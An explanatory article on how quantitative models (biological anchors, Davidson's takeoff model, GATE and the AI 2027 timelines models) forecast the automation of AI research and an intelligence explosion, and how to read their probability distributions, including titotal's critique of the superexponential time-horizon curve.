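# Forecasting the date of an intelligence explosion: models of automated AI research and how to read their probability distributions

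## What is being forecast, and how does a distribution express it?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen within months. Computer scientists have long speculated about machines that design their own successors, and several groups have recently built quantitative models to estimate when this process will happen. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, has 33 adjustable inputs. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, has 8. Any headline year from such a model comes from a probability distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over many possible dates.

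Researchers disagree about whether the explosion will happen at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Alarm among AI safety researchers rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, but *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) noted that many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested.

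### The feedback loop

The forecasts start from a loop that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems take on more of the research and development (R&D) behind AI, and do it better and faster, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, the computing hardware ("compute") of a single leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

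Older technologies had loops like this too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work passes to machines, which could eventually be all of it. The loop can run through hardware or software. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

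Several constraints slow the feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, training needs data, and a single training run can take three months or more. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the added research effort more than offsets these constraints.

Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 (cited by Chan and colleagues). The figure is self-reported, and code is only one part of research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

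### Why the date needs a definition

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that nobody could identify the exact moment when recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems, begins. It also lists the different events that people date when they discuss "timelines", including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, the removal of humans from AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people could agree about the whole course of the future and still give dates years apart because they are dating different events.

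A forecast also needs a clear definition of the event it predicts, or no one can show that it was wrong. Anthropic has predicted the arrival of "powerful AI", and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define that phrase precisely enough for events to confirm or refute the prediction.

Forecasters therefore estimate when AI will reach certain milestones, each defined as a level of ability, and treat the explosion as the period between them. The following definitions come from the AI Futures Project, and the wording for the automated coder comes from its August 2026 update.

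| Milestone | In plain words | The test behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), from the April 2025 *AI 2027* model | Does any coding task of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | Matches a company whose coders all equal its best one, with each working 30 times faster and existing in 30 copies |
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | In a present-day company, on 5% of its compute, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
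| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research, so that the company no longer needs human researchers | On 1% of the compute, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up of copies of the top researcher; also passes the AC test |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States |
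| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The test for ASI measures these leads in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI has to be 9 above that median. The project uses TED-AI as its working definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which others define in many ways.

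Changing a definition can move a forecast date even when nobody's view of the world has changed. AC requires less efficiency than SC, so a company can reach it sooner. SAR kept its name, but its definition became easier to meet. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a SAR had to match the best researchers sped up 30 times and copied 30 times over, and now it only has to match the best researchers. METR's smaller model forecasts when 99% of AI R&D will be automated, which is a different event from AC or SAR, so its result is not directly comparable with a date for either.

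### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines are the dates when milestones arrive, and takeoff is the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks readers to distinguish the two. Someone can believe that AI will soon fully automate AI R&D without believing that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, follows the loop step by step to show where it could fail. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. If experiments run short of compute, even a large increase in labour may add little to the total effort. For this reason he regards an explosion as "far from inevitable", though he expects full automation to make progress much faster even if progress never becomes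 self-accelerating.

In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the passage from SAR to ASI takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and ASI isn't reached until more compute is available. An early date for SAR therefore doesn't determine how soon ASI follows. Headlines tend not to distinguish the two milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), for example, use "intelligence explosion" in the title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, but they chiefly forecast SAR, which marks the start of the explosion in their model.

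### Four quantities inside the models

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that finds a training method needing half the calculations for the same result has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. Measuring this efficiency requires choosing a test of whether two systems are equally capable. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now displays progress by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

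Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The horizon is longer at a lower success rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter. If he is right, a model based on benchmark horizons will give dates that are too early, unless its milestone is set at a correspondingly longer horizon.

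Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that engineers code twice as fast, but it does not double the pace of AI progress, because research also depends on slow experiments that occupy scarce computers. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress is much bigger than a 1.7x gain in employees' productivity.

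Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. When AI does all the coding, the supply of compute limits how many experiments a company can run, but a company with better taste can learn much more from the same number. The AI Futures Project therefore expects taste to drive most of any intelligence explosion that software alone produces.

### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

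No one knows these quantities exactly, and small differences in them shift the date by years. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. For example, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own values into a model that Davidson designed and read a Monte Carlo analysis of it.

A very small model shows the steps. The AI Futures Project published one like it in August 2026. In this type of model, the extra speed from AI (coding uplift minus one) doubles at fixed intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. The round numbers used here are invented.

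1. Choose the inputs. This model needs today's uplift, the time the extra speed takes to double, and the uplift at which coding counts as automated.
2. Give each input a range. The doubling time might lie anywhere from under three months to several years, with about eight months the likeliest value and a small chance that growth stalls for good.
3. Run many futures. Each run draws one value for every input and works out a date. If uplift stands at 2x today and has to reach 17x, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 16, which is four doublings. At eight months each they take 32 months; at thirty months each they take ten years.
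4. Count the arrivals by year.

Suppose that 1,000 runs come out like this:

| Year | Runs in which the milestone arrives | Share of runs that have arrived so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 150 | 20% |
| 3 | 200 | 40% |
| 4 | 150 | 55% |
| 5 | 100 | 65% |
| 6 to 10 | 200 | 85% |
| 11 to 30 | 80 | 93% |
| No arrival by year 30 | 70 | |

A graph of arrivals per year is the density curve. Its peak is the mode, or modal year, which is the year most likely to contain the milestone, here year 3. A graph of the last column is the cumulative curve, which never falls because a milestone can't be undone once it has arrived. A percentile is the year in which the cumulative curve reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile falls in year 2. The 50th percentile is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. It falls in year 4, later than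 the mode, because the slow futures form a long right tail. The 90th percentile lies somewhere between years 11 and 30.

The word "mode" has caused some confusion in this field. In the LessWrong discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader took it to mean a story written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. One of AI 2027's authors replied that, for timelines, it meant the most likely year.

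The cumulative curve in the example levels off below 100%. Real forecasts usually include some probability of "never" or of dates beyond the end of the calendar, such as "after 2100". The milestone may need an idea that nobody finds, or data and energy may run short. A run in which the milestone never arrives has no date, so there is no average date over all runs, but there is a median as long as more than half the runs arrive. The probability of no arrival can delay the median a great deal. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of ever arriving, her median is the date by which five-sixths of that 60% has accumulated. If she counts only the futures in which it arrives, her median is the much earlier date by which half of the 60% has accumulated.

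Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, so its late dates don't account for political delays such as a government ordering a halt.

More runs make the curves smoother but not more accurate. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulation computes what those guesses imply together. All the runs also use the same equations, so a mistake in the equations shifts every run, and the width of the distribution doesn't reveal the mistake.

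### Model output and the forecaster's own view

For that reason, forecasters often publish two distributions, the model's raw output and an all-things-considered forecast, which is their final view after adjusting that output for what the model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of December 2025 show how far a model's output can be from a forecaster's own view. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and does not treat training data as a separate bottleneck. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median that his own inputs produced but widened the distribution in both directions, which left a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050.

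Such adjustments can also shorten a forecast. The model gives a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, who joined the AI Futures Project's forecasts in August 2026, thought the model was overconfident, so he cut two of its probabilities for AC, from 70% to 60% and from nearly 90% to 80%.

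Anyone can rerun the model on the project's website, but they can judge a personal adjustment only by the reasons given for it. Lifland has one precedent in his favor, because he had also dated the superhuman coder later than the *AI 2027* model did, and by the end of 2025 he judged that his date looked more accurate.

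## How did compute-based models first date the automation of AI research?

Before benchmark trends were long enough to extrapolate, forecasters predicted when advanced AI would arrive by estimating how much computation its training would take and when someone could afford it. An older version of this method compared computers with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. The models of the 2020s estimated the computation needed to train a mind rather than to run one, and then added the work that AI does on AI research.

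### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted a long report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* predicted that it would affect millions of dollars in funding. The report forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is a broader event than the automation of AI research.

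Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* divides Cotra's calculation into two questions: how much compute would training take with 2020 algorithms, and when could a project afford that much? Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The numbers are so large that only the exponent matters much, and raising it by one means ten times as much compute.

To answer the first question, Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Nobody knows what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six possible answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

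| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
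| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which assume that the model does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does. They estimate its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in present-day networks. They then estimate the number of training examples from scaling laws, which relate a network's size to the data it needs. The length of each example is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.)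 Cotra considered effective horizons from one second to a billion seconds and named their length as her largest source of uncertainty.

She answered the second question by extending three trends. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Together, these trends would raise effective compute about tenfold every two and a half years. She also set limits, such as that prices would stop falling after a millionfold improvement and spending would stop growing at 1% of the largest economy's output.

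The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The ceilings help to explain why the 90th percentile fell after 2100, since the trends can level off before the highest requirements become affordable. Cotra thought the model overstated the near-term chances, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the long-term ones, because researchers would find other routes to transformative AI.

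### The Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's trends ran on regardless of what AI could do. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model, which builds in the feedback loop. It works like this:

1. Set the compute requirement for AGI, which Davidson defined as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
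2. Set the gap between AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%. His best guess was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, so the 20% level lies at 10^32. Interpolation fills in the percentages between.
3. Read off how much of the work in AI research the current best system can automate.
4. Combine human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments into a total research input.
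5. Use a growth equation to turn that input into better software, and a similar one for hardware.
6. Update effective compute with the results, and return to step 3.

Spending also rises along the way, because investors see what partly automated work is worth.

The growth equation comes from economics. *GATE* (2025), a later model by Epoch AI, writes it in this form:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

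S is software efficiency and I is the research input. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra input helps, and θ fits the equation to present growth. GATE uses a φ of 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by a fifth. For research labour, the paper starts from a λ of about 0.4, so doubling the workforce speeds up software progress by about a third. The ratio of λ to φ is the returns ratio, which matters most once AI does all the research.

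Even partial automation speeds up research. If AI took over 20% of research tasks and people moved to the others, each remaining task would have 1.25 times as many people. Davidson estimated a 1.3x speed-up at 20% automation of AI R&D and 1.8x at 40%. In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

There is little evidence for the size of the gap. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs roughly ten times the training compute, so the gap could be as small as a factor of ten. Jobs are also hard to automate partially because their tasks depend on one another, which also suggests a small gap. But the gap could be large, because computers have always been far better at some tasks than at others. AI may use its memory, speed and plentiful data to do a fifth of human work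 long before it can do the rest. Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and he expected the tasks of a whole economy to vary more.

His probabilities for the length of takeoff are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and they depend on which points mark the start and end of takeoff.

| Takeoff takes less than | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in AI R&D | World economy, if his median requirement were 10^31 FLOP |
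|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The figures concern what AI could readily do, which may be years ahead of what companies let it do. Takeoff looks slower when measured in AI R&D because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to be able to do 20% of research tasks before it could do 20% of tasks in the economy, so the feedback loop is already running when the economic measurement starts. Neither measurement includes the step from AGI to superintelligence, which he guessed would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. He called all these numbers unstable, especially the 10% probability for three months.

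### GATE

GATE keeps the compute requirement and the gap but places them inside a model of the world economy. As AI takes over tasks, output grows, and part of it pays for more chips and research. The growth equation measures research as spending, without counting human and AI researchers separately. The feedback loop therefore runs through the whole economy, and GATE forecasts when all economic tasks will be automated.

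*GATE* (2025) gives a date of 2034 with its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project. When Epoch AI announced the model, it advised against reading the outputs as precise predictions and claimed only that the world could probably assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task.

One reason for caution is that the investment decisions come from an imaginary planner who knows in advance that automation will succeed. With the default settings, this planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. By the paper's own estimate, major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. One optional setting weakens the planner's incentive to invest in research, and another makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible.

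A second problem has the opposite effect, making the date later. GATE takes its central requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra, whose estimate assumes the algorithms of 2020. But GATE counts software progress only from 2025, so it seems to leave out five years of progress. At the rate the paper cites for language models, including those years would make the requirement about a hundred times smaller.

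### A worked example

A simple example with round numbers shows how the requirement and the gap each affect the forecast. Suppose that the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 and that effective compute grows tenfold every two years. Once AI can do 20% of tasks, growth becomes 2.5 times as fast, or tenfold every 0.8 years. In the real models, growth speeds up gradually rather than suddenly.

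If the requirement is 10^36 and the gap is 10^4, the 20% level is 10^32. That level is six factors of ten away and takes twelve years to reach. The last four factors take another 3.2 years, so full automation arrives early in 2040.

| Requirement | Gap | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 10^4 | Early 2027 | Early 2030 | 3.2 years |
| 10^36 | 10^2 | Early 2041 | Mid-2042 | 1.6 years |
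| 10^36 | 10^4 | Early 2037 | Early 2040 | 3.2 years |
| 10^36 | 10^6 | Early 2033 | Late 2037 | 4.8 years |
| 10^41 | 10^4 | Early 2047 | Early 2050 | 3.2 years |

Each extra factor of ten in the compute requirement delays full automation by two years. GATE allows requirements from 10^33 to 10^41, a range that alone spreads the dates over 16 years. Changing the gap from 10^2 to 10^6 moves the final date by less than five years but triples the length of takeoff.

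With the requirement fixed, a wider gap also brings full automation earlier, because AI starts to help with research sooner. In the example, narrowing the gap enough to make takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, and Davidson found the same ratio in his full model. He also expected faster takeoffs if AGI were easy to build, because a low requirement leaves less room for a gap.

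The growth rate matters as much as either input. If effective compute grew tenfold every year instead of every two years, the central case would move from 2040 to 2032, and the 16-year spread would shrink to eight years.

### How the dates fared

When Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, his settings gave AGI in about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra's forecast of 2050 and Davidson's of 2040 are now mainly of historical interest.

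One of the errors was Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Davidson knew of some of this evidence in 2023 and listed faster software progress among his reasons for expecting AGI sooner than he had a few years before. He still thought AGI was unlikely by 2030.

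The revision changed only the growth rates, which are measurable, so it provides little evidence about whether the brain was a good guide to the compute requirement. Nobody can observe that requirement until a system meets it.

### Is the brain good evidence?

The main objection to the method is that a brain's computation may be a poor guide to how much a machine needs. Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of 10^13, and she weighted them by judgment. There is already evidence against the lowest figures. By her estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. The largest training run known when Epoch AI wrote the GATE paper used 50 times as much and didn't produce AGI. Cotra had adjusted this lifetime anchor upwards and given it little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, a program that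 plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

With so much freedom in the inputs, forecasters can also easily get the answer they expect. In an online discussion, one forecaster said he had replaced the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters must be starting with an intuition and then choosing parameters to fit it. The forecaster answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

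Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defended biological anchors as the best method then available for a best guess, while admitting that it had little history behind it. A follow-up post presented the method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. The AI Futures Project adds that the approach has a surprisingly good record, since Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done well compared with what their contemporaries would have said. Their record supports forecasting from the growth of compute, which they took seriously decades before most people did. It is weaker support for using the brain to estimate how much compute is required, because Moravec's first date proved wrong and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not yet passed.

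The AI Futures Project still models the growth of training compute, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is required. It now estimates this by extrapolating AI performance on benchmarks, mainly METR's time horizons for coding tasks.

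## How did the AI 2027 model reach its dates, and did the method hold up?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company builds a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the modelling behind that date. It presents two models of when the leading company would have an SC for its own use. Lifland and Jurkovic each ran both models with their own inputs, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch provided a third set for the second model. In every version, 2027 was among the most likely years. Both models assume that no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown occurs.

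### Extending the trend in time horizons

The first model, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's trend in coding time horizons to the horizon an SC would need. The table gives the median of each input, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, no range | Same |
| Horizon that an SC needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
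| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of internal AI systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |
| Speed-up of software progress once an SC exists | 8.5x (2.5x to 40x) | 5.5x (2x to 20x) |

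The starting horizon is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run trend and faster recent trends. Horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, but the 3.5-month estimate came from few data points.

The two forecasters disagreed most about the horizon an SC needs. Lifland guessed that an SC would have to complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks give clearer feedback than real work and because METR timed people who didn't already know the code. On some of METR's own software problems, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers only reach a horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI with a horizon of a month might already automate much of AI research.

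All these durations are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's 1.5 months (about 250 hours) and a little over sixteen to reach Lifland's ten years (20,000 hours). How long the doublings take depends on the shape of the growth curve.

| Shape of growth | Jurkovic's 10 doublings | Lifland's 16.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
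| Superexponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |
| Subexponential: each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 72 months | 168 months |

Superexponential growth is nearly as likely as exponential growth in both sets of inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that a person needs few new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, and more to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data.

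The superexponential case has a peculiar property that is easy to work out by hand. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months, 3.28 months and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 45 months. Starting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, and it passes every finite threshold before then. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months in an exponential run but only 8 in a superexponential one.

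The model then adds the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead of internal systems over public ones. Finally, it treats all the durations so far as months of progress at the 2024 pace, and shortens them as AI speeds up research. The forecasters assume that half of progress in 2024 came from software and half from more compute. In the model, AI assistance speeds up only the software half, so with Lifland's median speedup of 8.5x, overall progress is (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast by the time the SC arrives. Because progress accelerates, the horizon grows faster than exponentially in calendar time, even in runs labeled exponential.

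### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, which separately estimates each difference between benchmark tasks and real work. The first model accounts for these differences only by raising the required horizon.

The model begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. The median human expert scores 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 with many attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic called the benchmark saturated at an average of 1.5, roughly what they expected from the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed a ceiling of about 2, which put saturation in 2026. The model used the forecasters' own adjusted estimates of the saturation date. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to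 January 2031.

After saturation, the AI has to cross seven gaps in order, each with a harder milestone than the last. The estimates are in months at the 2024 pace of progress, again with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Well-specified software projects that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
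| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
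| Cost and speed | All this with 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's total is the largest even though its estimate for the time-horizon gap is the smallest. Most of the difference comes from engineering complexity, feedback, cost and the catch-all entry. Except on cost, the forecasters had little data and made much less rigorous estimates. On feedback, FutureSearch noted that AI agents called RE-Bench's scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts. Agents that depend so heavily on instant scores may struggle with work that doesn't provide them. Lifland expected the skills to carry over more easily,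 but he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly exceeded the real-world effect he saw.

The true median of the total is higher than these sums because each gap has a long right tail. In the model, a run with one large gap is also likely to have others, which widens the spread of dates. The model then applies the speed-up from AI assistance as before. From around 2028 it slows the human contribution to progress, and from 2029 it halves the growth of compute, on the grounds that companies can't keep increasing staff and spending at the same rate.

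### The percentiles

The next table puts the outputs together, including the revisions that Lifland made to his own forecasts in May 2025.

| Forecast for the SC | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time-horizon extension** | | | |
| Lifland, April 2025 | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2025 | 2027 | 2033 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
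| **Benchmarks-and-gaps** | | | |
| Lifland, April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2028 | After 2050 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2025 | 2027 | 2044 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | 2026 | 2032 | After 2050 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |
| **All-things-considered** | | | |
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | 2027 | 2033 | After 2050 |

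FutureSearch and Jurkovic ran the same equations and got medians five years apart. Lifland's final estimate was later than those from both of his models, mostly because he thought the factors the models left out were more likely to delay the superhuman coder (SC) than to bring it forward.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's structure and code. The AI Futures Project replied at length in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It paid $500 to titotal as a bounty for finding mistakes and another $500 to Peter Johnson, who had examined the code independently.

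titotal's central complaint was about the superexponential curve. Its date for an infinite horizon is the first doubling time divided by the 10% shrinkage, and the starting horizon appears nowhere in that formula. One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the SC was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035.

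A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than one of 15 minutes, so it needs about 36 more doublings. If each doubling takes a constant 4.5 months, the extra doublings delay the SC by more than 13 years. In a superexponential run with Lifland's threshold, they delay it by eight months, before any speed-up from AI assistance. Johnson argued that because superexponential runs made up 40 to 45% of the total, they largely determined the early half of the distribution, regardless of the other inputs.

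The authors replied that the test lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the first doubling to match. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. If each doubling is quicker than the last, an AI with a much shorter horizon must be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. Going back 36 doublings on the same curve gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the AI would take about 160 years to reach a horizon of 15 minutes.

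That answers the nanosecond test, since nobody should expect the model to work with an absurd starting point and an unchanged doubling time. The dependence on the shrinkage rate is a more serious problem. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 5% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months. At 10% it takes 45 months, and at 15% it takes 30. The April model used 10% in every superexponential run, and Lifland replaced that with a range in May.

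### Does the horizon really grow that way?

titotal found little justification for this particular curve. One of the original arguments even pointed the wrong way. A footnote had claimed that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them, which would strengthen the case for accelerating growth. But if older systems waited longer for release, their abilities were older than METR's graph makes them look, and the true trend is slower. The authors withdrew the argument.

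But they kept the curve, and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that a horizon is measured in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit to its horizon. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Their second argument is that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these should improve at all long tasks together.

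titotal doubted that this could happen so abruptly. On the model's median settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before any help from AI researchers. Five weeks is too short for much new compute or data, and probably too short to train a new system.

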